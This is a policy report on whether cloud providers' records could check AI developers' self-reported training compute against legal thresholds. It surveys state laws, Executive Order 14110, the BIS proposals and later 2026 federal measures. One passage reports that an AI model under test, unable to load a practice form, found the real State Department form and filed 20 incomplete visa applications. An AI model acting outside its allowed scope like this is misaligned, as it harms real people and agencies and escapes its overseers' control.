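# Checking AI developers' reported training compute against cloud provider records

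## What does a second report on a training run add?

Several laws now apply to artificial intelligence (AI) models trained with more than a stated amount of computation. The company that trained such a model, its developer, must follow rules on safety testing, incident reports or public disclosure. Developers count the computation themselves, but many train on chips owned by someone else, usually a cloud provider, which rents out computing capacity and keeps its own records for billing. Those records could be used to check the developer's figure. Researchers have proposed this, and in 2023 the US government set out to make cloud providers report some of their customers' training.

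Suppose a developer tells a regulator that its new model took 8 × 10^25 operations to train. That is a fifth below the legal threshold of 10^26, so on this figure the developer has no obligations under that law. If the developer left out slightly more than a fifth of the true total, by mistake or on purpose, the model is above the threshold, and nobody outside the company could tell from the figure alone. The developer rented all the chips from one cloud provider, which still has the bills. Could the regulator tell from those?

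A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication on numbers with a fractional part. A FLOP count measures an amount of work, while FLOP/s, operations per second, measures speed. People often confuse the two. Nearly all of the work happens on accelerators, chips built for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs. A large model needs thousands of them at once, joined by a fast network into a cluster so that they can work on one job. That job is a training run, in which the accelerators process a huge body of data and keep adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. The model's training compute is the total number of operations, and a compute threshold is a legal cutoff set at some amount of training compute. A cluster with a top speed of 10^20 FLOP/s would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or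 about twelve days, if it ran at top speed throughout, which no real cluster does.

The developer in the example knows how big the model is, how much data went through it, which jobs fed into the finished product and which were discarded experiments. The cloud provider knows less, and about different things. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of the technical means for overseeing AI chips, the provider's records cover the type of accelerators and how they connect, the hours each customer had them, the power they drew and the network traffic they generated. The bill is usually in accelerator-hours, each of which is one accelerator assigned to a customer for one hour, and it doesn't name the models.

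In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue that cloud providers should have a formal role in AI regulation. They think providers could probably work out from data they already hold whether a customer is training a large model and roughly how much compute the job used. They say providers could not learn finer details, such as what data the developer trained on, without seeing the customer's code and data.

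The developer reports the operations that went into a model. The cloud provider can add how much capacity the customer had available, which sets an upper limit on the operations those chips could have performed. If the limit is below 10^26, the developer in the example could not have crossed that threshold on those chips. If it is above, the regulator has a reason to ask what the remaining hours were used for, but this alone would not show that the developer lied.

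Much of the value of a cloud provider's record comes from who made it and why. The provider logged the hours to get paid, not to inform a regulator, and the customer had good reason to dispute any hours it never received. A developer that wants to understate its compute therefore needs either the provider's cooperation or a plausible explanation for the hours it left out. The record also exists when the developer reports nothing, which is useful because a company that stays silent about a large run is harder to catch than one that submits a suspicious number.

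Heim and colleagues compare the arrangement to banks, which must verify their customers' identities and keep records so that authorities can trace illicit money, and to airlines, which keep passenger records. They want a similar intermediary in AI because self-reporting may become unreliable as companies gain more from obscuring what they do. They base this argument on incentives, not on a documented case of a developer misstating its compute.

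### Why the laws count operations

Lawmakers would presumably prefer to regulate dangerous capabilities directly, but nobody can test a model before it exists. A developer does have an estimate of the compute before a training run begins, because it has to decide how many accelerators to book and for how long. California's Senate Bill 53 makes use of that estimate. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a company becomes a "frontier developer" once it has started training a model and either has used or "intends to use" enough computing power to cross the threshold.

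Ansari lists three properties that make compute attractive to regulators. Large training runs need buildings full of hardware and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Governments can restrict who gets advanced chips. Operations can also be counted, and the count is a usable proxy for capability because models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable.

A compute threshold is a rough proxy, and it soon becomes outdated. Ansari cites an estimate that training compute for the leading models has doubled about every six months, while the thresholds set in law stay fixed. At that pace, training compute grows tenfold, from 10^25 to 10^26, in about twenty months. The European Union (EU) already has this problem. Its threshold dates from 2023, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models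 would probably pass it within months, that experts and EU governments had urged an update, and that the European Commission had not committed to one. Updating the threshold would change which models the rules cover, but someone would still have to establish whether a given model exceeds it.

The EU figure is in Article 51 of the AI Act, which Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* reproduces. Uuk's *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (2026) summarises the duties that follow from it. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three American state laws as enacted. "Large" developers in the table are those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates.

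| Law | Threshold | What crossing it triggers | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | A presumption of "high impact capabilities", which brings model evaluations, adversarial testing, serious-incident reports and cybersecurity duties | Enforceable from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | A transparency report at release and incident reports within 15 days; large developers must also publish a safety framework | January 2026 |
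| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Similar duties, with incident reports within 72 hours; large developers must also register with the state | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 | Similar duties to New York's, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |

The developer with the 8 × 10^25 model is therefore below the threshold in all three states but at eight times the threshold in Europe. The laws also count slightly different operations. The EU counts the floating-point operations used in training, while the states count integer operations too. The totals in all three state laws explicitly include later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material changes the developer makes to an existing model. A cloud provider's bill doesn't divide hours into these categories.

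### Who counts, and who checks

The reports that the state laws require don't have to include training compute. California's transparency report must give the model's release date, the languages and forms of output it supports, its intended uses and a way to contact the developer. The reports in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* follow the same pattern. New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement covering names, addresses, owners and contacts. The developer decides for itself whether it has crossed 10^26, and if it decides that it hasn't, it has nothing to file under these rules. The imagined developer that reports 8 × 10^25 is therefore disclosing more than any of the three states requires.

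Illinois is the first US state to require an outside audit, but only for companies that already count as large frontier developers. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted documents, and checks whether the company complied with its duties on frameworks and transparency. A company that puts its training compute at 8 × 10^25, below the threshold, doesn't have to hire an auditor. The audit may well give the state useful information about developers that admit to exceeding the threshold, but a compute check would be meant to find those that exceed it without saying so.

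New York came closer to a test that a cloud provider's invoices could have informed. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the original act defined large developers as those that spent more than $5 million on compute for a single frontier model and more than $100 million on compute in total, and invoices state spending directly. The amended act replaced the spending test with the revenue test, which a regulator can check against company accounts. It kept 10^26 operations as the definition of a frontier model but gives cloud providers no part in checking that number. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies that only host models developed by others do not count as frontier developers.

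Ansari reached the same conclusion about the EU, the US and the UK in April 2026. All three rely on figures that developers report about themselves, and none has an independent technical means of verifying that the figures are accurate or that developers have disclosed every relevant run. This is one researcher's reading, and it fits the UK poorly because British testing of new models works by voluntary agreement and has no compute threshold to verify. It also came out before Illinois passed its law. Still, the three state laws support it, since none of them requires a cloud provider to report anything about a customer's training run.

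The American part of that survey's finding concerns Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. Besides large training runs, the order covered large clusters, meaning those with a theoretical top speed above 10^20 FLOP/s and internal networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. Section 4.2 required the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company, individual or organisation that acquired, developed or possessed such a cluster, including a developer with its own data centre. The survey needs correcting on this point, because Ansari describes the cluster duty as one on cloud providers. The reports were to give each cluster's existence, location and total computing power, so a regulator would have learned how fast the machines could go but not what anyone ran on them. Cloud providers had a separate duty concerning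 foreign customers who trained large models.

California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions. The factors it must consider include whether the definitions are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer" and whether a company can tell before training begins that the law will cover it. The legislature is free to ignore the recommendations.

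### Who rents and who owns

A second report requires a second company, so a good deal depends on whose chips the leading developers use.

- OpenAI built its models in partnership with Microsoft, and in November 2025 it announced a $38 billion contract with Amazon Web Services as well.
- Anthropic has worked with two outside suppliers, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud, since at least 2023.
- Google runs its own data centres and rents out capacity through Google Cloud, which makes it a developer and a cloud provider at once.
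- Meta also runs its own data centres, and Heim and colleagues gave it in 2024 as an example of a company that supplies computing mainly to itself.
- xAI built a cluster called Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024 to train its own models.

Contracts change quickly, and whether a developer rents or owns its chips matters more than who supplies them. When OpenAI or Anthropic trains on rented chips, a separate company with its own accounts and lawyers holds a record of the hours. When Google, Meta or xAI trains on its own cluster, the usage logs may be just as detailed, but they belong to the company whose figure the regulator wants to check. Heim and colleagues anticipated this and argued that a developer should not be able to escape oversight by labelling its usage internal. They would count a company's own data-centre arm as a compute provider, with the duties that go with it. That would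 give the regulator a second document, though both would come from the same company.

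## Which training runs did Executive Order 14110 cover twice?

Executive Order 14110 gave reporting duties to both developers and cloud providers. Their reports could have provided the cross-check that the state laws lack, but only if both companies had to report the same training run. Whether they did depended on who counted as American and who counted as foreign, and the answer changed when the Commerce Department later drafted rules to carry out the order.

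### What section 4.2 required

Section 4.2(a)(i) of Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), directed the Commerce Department to collect information from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models. These are broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of weights that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. The companies had to report their ongoing and planned training, who owned and held the weights, how they protected the training and the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for a model's flaws.

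Training compute determined whether a developer had to report, but the order itself didn't require the developer to state the figure. Commerce could presumably have asked for it as part of the information on training.

Section 4.2(a)(ii) added the duty to report large clusters. Section 4.2(b) required Commerce to set the technical thresholds for both duties and supplied interim ones. Under the interim thresholds, a model counted if its training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 if the developer trained it mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. A cluster counted if it had a fast network, a top speed of 10^20 FLOP/s, and all its machines in a single data centre.

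Section 4.2(c) covers cloud providers, which it calls "Infrastructure as a Service providers". It required Commerce to propose rules making US providers report whenever a foreign person used their service to train a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. At a minimum, the provider would have to identify the foreign person and disclose that the training run existed. Foreign resellers would have to pass on the same information about their own customers.

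Section 4.2(c)(iii) set a stricter interim test for these cloud reports than for developers' reports. The model had to need more than 10^26 operations, and the customer also had to train it on a cluster that met the whole single-site definition. Heim and colleagues estimate that a customer would need about 60,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators for 90 days, at 34% of their top speed, to reach 10^26 operations. That implies a cluster with a top speed of about 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, less than half of what section 4.2(c)(iii) required. A developer would have had to report that run, but a cloud provider would not, even if the customer were foreign. The order didn't specify which number format to use when calculating top speed, and accelerators run faster with shorter formats, so an official could perhaps have counted the same cluster as large enough. Whichever format was used, a cloud provider would not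 have had to report a run split between two data centres that were each too small by themselves.

### What the two proposals added

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, published the proposed cloud rules first, in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (January 2024). A US cloud provider would have to report a covered transaction within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it. A provider would count as knowing about a covered transaction if it was aware of a high probability of one or deliberately avoided finding out.

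The report would contain the foreign customer's name, address and payment details, the accelerator model, the expected start and end dates, and the estimated number of operations. The proposed rules therefore explicitly required the cloud provider, rather than the developer, to report a compute figure.

The provider would have had to base that figure mostly on a forecast rather than billing records, because 15 days after a deal the customer might have used few or none of its accelerator-hours. The easiest forecast to obtain would have been the customer's own. If a report turned out to be "inaccurate when filed", the provider would have had to correct it, but an honest forecast that the customer later exceeded doesn't clearly fit that description. BIS could have asked for more information later, and the provider would have had 15 days to answer. Without such a request, the second report, from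 the cloud provider, might well have repeated the developer's estimate.

The January proposal did not set its own compute threshold. BIS intended to publish the technical conditions separately and revise them as the technology changed. ChinaTalk's *Can BIS Control the Cloud*, a commentary on the proposal, pointed out that cloud providers would need a clearer definition, based on something they could measure in advance, before they could apply the rule.

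The rules for developers and clusters followed in September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). They applied to every "covered U.S. person", meaning any US citizen, permanent resident, organisation formed under US law (including its foreign branches), or individual located in the United States. Each quarter, a covered person would notify BIS of any training run above 10^26 operations, or any large cluster, that it had or planned to have within six months. BIS would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven more quarters before it could stop reporting.

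BIS thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time. It had already sent a mandatory survey to known developers in January 2024, so the proposal would have made a one-time survey regular. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* warned that quarterly notices might miss sudden breakthroughs. It recommended ad hoc reports and a voluntary reporting channel for employees and third parties. A cloud provider could in principle have used that channel to report an American customer, though it would have had little obvious reason to do so.

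The September proposal also changed several of the order's technical conditions:

- The minimum link speed for a cluster rose from 100 to 300 gigabits per second.
- Companies would calculate a cluster's top speed "without sparsity". Sparsity is a chip feature that skips some multiplications by zero and can double the speed a manufacturer advertises, so excluding it made 10^20 harder to reach on paper.
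- The requirement that all the machines stand in one data centre disappeared. Two sites with fast enough links between them could now count as one cluster.
- Models trained mainly on biological data moved to a separate survey.
- The 10^26 threshold now applied to a training run, where the order had applied it to a model.

The last change could have exempted some developers that trained a model in stages. A developer that used two stages of 6 × 10^25 operations each would exceed the order's interim threshold, because the model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations in total. Under the proposal, it would have to report only if BIS treated the two stages as one run. The proposal defined a training run as any process by which a model learns from data, explicitly including fine-tuning, but had no rule for adding successive runs together.

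### Five cases

The table assumes that both proposals had taken effect as drafted and that the order's interim test still applied to the cloud reports. Each run exceeds 10^26 operations and uses a cluster that meets every version of the definition. "US" and "foreign" refer to the company's legal status, not to where the chips are.

| Case | Developer reports | Cloud provider reports | Who tells Commerce about the run |
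|---|---|---|---|
| US developer on a US cloud | The run | The cluster, but not the run | Developer only |
| Foreign developer on a US cloud | Nothing | The run and the cluster | Cloud provider only |
| US developer on its own cluster | The run and the cluster | No cloud provider is involved | Developer only |
| US developer on a foreign cloud | The run | Nothing | Developer only |
| Foreign developer on a foreign cloud | Nothing | Nothing | Nobody |

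Commerce would not have received two reports on the run in any of these cases. A cross-check would have been most useful for US developers on US clouds, because OpenAI and Anthropic both rent from American companies. But the cloud provider's cluster report would not have included the customer's name or hours of use.

The imagined developer with the 8 × 10^25 model is in this position too. By its own figure, it conducted no run above 10^26, so it would have nothing to report. Even if the true total were above the threshold, the cloud provider wouldn't have to report the run, because the customer is American.

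Some companies could have moved from one row of the table to another by changing a contract. As several companies had asked, BIS decided that a foreign subsidiary of a US cloud provider was not itself a US provider. A foreign developer that bought capacity from such a subsidiary instead of its American parent might have fallen outside the scheme. If the subsidiary was only reselling its parent's capacity, the reseller clauses could still have covered the developer.

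It is also unclear whether anyone had to report the cluster when a US developer used a foreign cloud. The draft September rules covered anyone "coming into possession" of a cluster but didn't define possession. A developer that rents a whole foreign cluster for two years could arguably possess it.

### Where two reports could have met

Read literally, Executive Order 14110 required both a foreign developer training on a US cloud and its cloud provider to report the same run, because Section 4.2(a)(i) applied to "companies", with no limit by nationality. A cross-check needs that overlap. Commerce removed it by confining the developer rules to covered US persons. Under its two proposals, developers reported only if they were domestic and cloud providers reported only on foreign customers, so the reports could almost never describe the same run. Commerce may have had little choice, since it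 would have struggled to get quarterly reports from a company with no American presence.

A few overlaps would have remained even under the proposals. Suppose a founder who lives in Beijing controls a company incorporated in Delaware, and the company trains a large model on a US cloud. The company would have had to report the run because it is a covered US person. The cloud provider would also have had to identify the company's beneficial owners, the individuals who substantially control it or own at least 25% of it. BIS would have exempted the account only if the company and all of its beneficial owners were US persons. Since the provider would have had to name the "foreign customer or foreign beneficial owner of the customer" in its report, it seems the provider would have reported this run too. If the founder moved to San Francisco, the provider would no longer have to report the run,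 because anyone located in the United States counted as a US person.

An American developer could have accidentally caused a run to be reported twice if its London subsidiary signed the cloud contract. A company formed under British law was a foreign person even if it had an American parent, so the cloud provider would have had to report the run. If the parent was conducting the training, it would have reported the run too. If the London office had been a branch of the American company instead of a separate company, only the developer would have reported the run.

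BIS gave an example of a third kind of overlap, in which an American company trains a model for a foreign client on machines it keeps in another company's building. The January proposal would have made the American company responsible for reporting the transaction, and the September proposal would have required it to report the run as a developer. Commerce could not have used one report to check the other, because the same company would have written both.

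BIS could also have asked cloud providers which American customers were training large models on their clusters. A provider that notified BIS of a cluster would receive follow-up questions, and the September draft required those questions to cover "any ongoing or planned activities related to training" dual-use foundation models. The proposal's introduction suggests that BIS meant something narrower, because it applies the training questions to cluster owners that also develop models, but the draft didn't rule out asking about customers.

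### Why the cloud duty stopped at foreign customers

The developer and cloud reports had different legal bases. Commerce based the developer and cluster reports on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make sure American industry can supply the national defence. It also lets the government collect information for studies of the country's industrial base. BIS reasoned that military equipment, signals intelligence and cybersecurity products increasingly depend on AI models, so the government needed to know which US companies could build the most capable ones and whether those models were safe and reliable.

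To require reports from cloud providers, Commerce relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president wide economic powers after he declares a national emergency over a foreign threat. The White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023) reported the order to Congress under that act and tied it to an emergency declared in April 2015 over malicious cyber activity. A later notice in the Federal Register (2026) describes the threat as cyber activity coming from, or directed by, people wholly or substantially outside the country. That description covers a foreign customer who trains a model for cyberattacks but not an American company training a chatbot on an American cloud, so Commerce would have had trouble using these powers to require a report about the chatbot.

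The two reports would have had different purposes as well. The January proposal also carried out a 2021 order meant to help investigators trace foreign hackers who rent American servers. BSA, a trade association for software companies, recommended that Commerce consider implementing the two orders separately because their goals differed. *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), urged BIS to explain more clearly which risks the AI reports were supposed to address and to go ahead with only the customer identification rules for the time being. An investigator looking for a hacker mostly needs a name, an address and a payment record, whereas someone checking a compute figure needs the accelerator-hours. BIS specified the identity details at length, but the only measure of computation it required was the estimate.

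The Defense Production Act might have let BIS get around the limit to foreign customers. In the passage that BIS quotes, the act allows the president to require reports from "any person", and to inspect that person's books and records, when necessary to administer the act. BIS was already using the act to make cloud providers report their clusters, and could have tried to make them report how many hours each large American customer used. It's unclear whether a court would have accepted this as part of an industrial study, and Commerce didn't propose it.

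### The proposal to add domestic customers

Heim and colleagues wanted the US government to extend the cloud providers' role to domestic customers. They argued that dangerous models could just as well come from American developers, and noted that the order had no method for verifying what those developers reported. Under their proposal, cloud providers would run know-your-customer (KYC) checks on domestic developers that use computing on the scale of the largest models, and keep records of their usage. The government could then compare these records with the developers' own reports, which would give it a second source on training runs by US developers on US clouds.

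The proposal also covers a narrower set of customers than the January rules. BIS wanted providers to verify the identity of every foreign customer, even one renting a single server. Heim and colleagues would cover only customers with access to enough computing to train a frontier model, and they expect any one cloud provider to have few of those. BIS's estimate that at most 15 companies exceeded its thresholds makes this plausible, at least for 2024.

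Heim and colleagues also think that usage below the reporting threshold can be relevant, partly because a company might divide its work between several providers. Records of such usage would also help in the case of the developer with the 8 × 10^25 model. If cloud providers only had to report runs above 10^26, the provider would first have to decide whether this run was above 10^26, which is the point in dispute. The regulator could make that comparison itself if the provider kept a record of all large customers' hours. Heim and colleagues present the plan as unfinished and want more work on its technical and legal problems before any government adopts it.

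One of those problems is customer confidentiality. The US-China Business Council, a trade group, told BIS that the Stored Communications Act prohibits cloud providers from disclosing customer records without legal process, apart from exceptions it considered irrelevant (USCBC 2024). It was objecting to reports on foreign customers, but its argument seems to apply to American customers too. This is the legal opinion of a group whose members would have had to comply. Congress could settle the matter by writing an exception into law. Commerce would have a harder time creating one by regulation, because a regulation can't override a statute.

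USCBC also complained that BIS expected cloud providers to know whether a transaction could lead to the training of a large model, which USCBC said was not feasible under current industry practice. This is a serious objection to the January design, which based the duty to report on what the customer was building. It is a weaker objection to a duty based on how many accelerator-hours the customer bought, because the provider already knows that number.

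## What happened to the US reporting scheme, and what remains?

The scheme lasted less than fifteen months. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. In that time the Commerce Department surveyed developers once and proposed its two sets of rules but finalised neither, so no cloud provider ever had to report a customer's training run under the order.

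### From the first survey to the revocation

BIS sent its mandatory survey to known developers on 26 January 2024 and later called it a pilot. Three days after the survey went out, Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that the White House wanted to know whether AI systems were safe before companies released them. The emphasis was on safety tests, for which the companies didn't yet have to follow a common standard, not on checking compute figures.

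The companies' answers are not public. BIS had collected them by the time it drafted its September 2024 proposal, but its Federal Register notice reveals very little about them. BIS cited a public count by the research group Epoch AI to support its statement that practically every model in use fell below 10^26 operations. It may have done this to keep the companies' answers confidential. Outsiders can't tell whether any developer gave BIS a compute figure or whether BIS tried to check one.

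BIS published the cloud proposal on 29 January 2024 and took comments until 29 April. The proposal for developers and clusters followed on 11 September, with comments due by 11 October. That left little time, because the Republican platform had promised to repeal the order and Trump won the election less than four weeks after comments closed. He revoked the order through Executive Order 14148, "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions" (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Three days later, Executive Order 14179 told agencies to review their actions under the old order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy.

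Commerce appears never to have finalised either proposal after that. It is less clear whether Commerce formally withdrew them, but this makes little practical difference because a proposed rule doesn't bind anyone.

The revocation removed the president's instruction to Commerce but left the underlying laws in place. The September draft cited the Defense Production Act and a 2012 order delegating powers under it, as well as Order 14110. Another administration could presumably send developers a new survey without new legislation, provided that Congress continues to renew the relevant parts of the act every few years.

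The cloud proposal also had an older basis, Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. Order 14148 revoked Biden's orders but not this one, so it appears to remain in force. It told Commerce to write rules requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Providers have no duty under it until Commerce issues final rules, and almost six years later Commerce doesn't seem to have done so. Final rules would not restore the reports on training runs, because Order 14110 required those. Cloud providers would have to check and keep records of foreign customers' names, addresses and payment details, but the order doesn't require them to send those records to Commerce.

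### What the objectors said

An agency normally answers public comments when it publishes the final rule. BIS never published one, so its only answers to the comments are the reasons it had already given in the proposal.

BIS estimated that all the companies together would spend 5,000 hours a year on the September reports. If fifteen companies had qualified, the most that BIS expected, each would have spent about 333 hours, or roughly two months of one person's time. That is very little work for a company that can keep 60,000 accelerators busy for three months. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, warned that the requirements could burden open-source projects and slow innovation. It's hard to see which projects these would have been in 2024, when by BIS's account almost no model had reached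 the threshold. The warning would be more convincing if the cost of 10^26 operations fell far enough for a small group to afford them.

Omaar also made a stronger objection, that a compute threshold can miss models that perform very well. Better verification wouldn't solve this problem. If a developer built a dangerous model with 10^25 operations, a regulator with perfect access to the cloud provider's records would learn only that the developer had truthfully reported a number below the threshold. BIS planned to update its technical conditions over time, but a new threshold could also miss such models.

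BIS agreed that the information was "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. The Defense Production Act prohibits the government from publishing survey answers unless the president decides that withholding them would be contrary to the national defence. This protects companies against disclosure by officials, but not against theft by spies. The Congressional Research Service has raised the same worry about a later order that would also gather details of advanced models in government systems.

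The use of a defence law to question AI companies was also controversial. A House subcommittee held a hearing on the order in March 2024 under the title "White House Overreach on AI". BIS usually conducts industrial surveys at the request of defence and other agencies, and asks about employment, supply chains, production and finances. Under the AI scheme, it would have asked companies for red-team results every quarter. BIS argued that the military itself relied on AI models and that the defence industry needed to prepare for enemies who used them. The argument is plausible but stretches the idea of an industrial survey a long way, and the order was revoked before any court had to rule on it.

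### The cluster duty in California's vetoed bill

California came closer than the federal government to giving cloud providers a duty concerning American customers. Its legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 in August 2024. Most of the bill was about developers, but section 22604 applied to anyone who operated a large computing cluster, which it defined much as Order 14110 had. Whenever a customer used enough computing to train a "covered model", the operator would have had to:

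- obtain the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
- repeat these checks before each further use on that scale
- keep a log of the internet addresses from which the customer connected, and when
- keep records of what it had done under the section for seven years, and give them to the state's attorney general on request
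- be able to shut down promptly everything the customer was using to train or run models.

A covered model was, broadly, one that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing at market prices to train. The bill also covered some models made by fine-tuning a covered model.

The cloud provider would have had to open a file on the developer that reports 8 × 10^25 operations if the developer had used enough computing hours to train a covered model. The developer's nationality would not have mattered. Its reported figure would not have mattered either, because the duty depended on how much computing the customer used, not on whether it admitted to training a covered model.

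The file would still have been of limited use for checking that figure. The bill didn't require the operator to report a compute estimate, or to report anything until the attorney general asked. An operator could hardly have decided whether the computing was sufficient without counting accelerator-hours, but the bill didn't explain how to convert hours into operations. An operator that assumed top speed would have opened the file after about a third as many accelerator-hours as one that assumed the 34% of top speed that Heim and colleagues use. To assess the customer's intentions, the operator would probably have relied on what the customer told it. Meta trains on its own machines, so it has no customer to check.

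Operators also faced small fines of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, with a total cap of $10 million for related violations.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of their use, which could give the public a false sense of security. His objection wasn't specific to the cluster duty, but SB 53, which California passed a year later, placed no duties on cluster operators.

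### The position in December 2026

No US law or policy in force in December 2026 requires a cloud provider to report how much compute a customer used to train a model.

| Measure | Is it binding? | Must anyone report training compute? | Must a cloud provider report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Yes, but the New York and Illinois duties start in 2027 | No | No |
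| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Not on companies | No | No |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No | No | No |
| Federal demand for incident reports, October 2026 | Officials call it mandatory but have stated no penalty | No | Only AI companies, about their own models |
| Federal remote-access rule, November 2026 | Yes | No | It may need a licence to serve companies from China and certain other countries |
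| Remote Access Security Act | No, only the House has passed it | No | Not unless BIS writes further rules |

The state laws are the only ones in the table that use 10^26 operations as a threshold. They carry fines of up to $1 million per violation in California, and up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones in New York. But a developer that hides a model above the threshold risks a fine only if someone finds out. A state attorney general who already suspected this could try to subpoena a cloud provider's records.

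Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, doesn't use compute. According to the Congressional Research Service, agencies are to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models" through classified tests of their performance in cyber operations. Developers may then give the government up to 30 days to examine a model before other trusted partners receive it. Testing capabilities partly answers Omaar's objection, since an efficient model can't avoid the tests because it used little compute. But developers have to offer their models for testing, and the Service notes that the arrangement will have gaps if major developers decline.

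The White House accord is voluntary too. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes it as a set of commitments on controls and audits that the leaders of six technology companies signed on 29 September. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so recent federal measures use the new term in their names. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the milestones that officials set with the companies on 3 December. By the end of the year, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety. A board committee is to review compliance by the end of January 2027.

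An auditor hired under the accord could examine training compute, but the milestones don't require it. The signatories are SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Amazon and Microsoft, which both rent computing to OpenAI and Anthropic, have not signed.

Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes how a model that Anthropic was testing was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications, some in May and the rest in August. Anthropic reported this to the government. The Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, then declared that AI developers must disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm.

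The Super Intelligence Force called incident reporting a national security obligation but didn't name a penalty for failing to report (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). Emil Michael, a defence official, is designing the reporting process, and the force has started work on a 120-day timetable (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Federal agencies have also published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training, according to Hoefer. Incident reports cover things a model did, so one might reveal a large training run if something went wrong during it, but a developer that undercounted the compute for a run without incidents would have no reason to file a report.

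### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The newest federal rule comes closest to using records that could be used to check a developer's reported compute, though its purpose is to enforce export controls. American rules already prevented Chinese companies from buying the most advanced accelerators, but BIS had advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, since the provider ships nothing to the user. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that large numbers of accelerators then went to Malaysia, Singapore and neighbouring countries, where data centres rented them to Chinese companies.

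The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. The rule's central requirement, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), is that a supplier needs a licence if it knows that covered accelerators are going to a data centre that provides more than a stated amount of computing capacity to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another listed country, or whose ultimate parent is. The capacity of linked data centres is added together, and access through an intermediary also counts. Data centre operators that already provide such access need a licence too, and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote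 Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) reports that they have 90 days from the effective date, until mid-February 2027, to comply.

The stated amount is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or TPP. An accelerator's TPP is its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. With 16-bit numbers, a common format for training:

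12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100s. Their combined top speed is less than a hundredth of the threshold for a large cluster under Order 14110. Even at top speed, 750 H100s would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations. The rule therefore applies to far smaller customers than the state laws are aimed at.

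A data centre operator knows how much capacity it has rented out, so the rule also mostly avoids the objection, raised against the January 2024 proposal, that providers couldn't know what a customer was training. BIS expects suppliers to keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers' ownership. If a data centre can't or won't provide enough information, that is a red flag the supplier must resolve.

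The rule still depends in some cases on what the chips are used for. Jones Day notes that it also requires a licence when someone uses remote access to train models for companies from the listed countries. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products, so an operator relying on the exemption needs some idea of what the customer runs.

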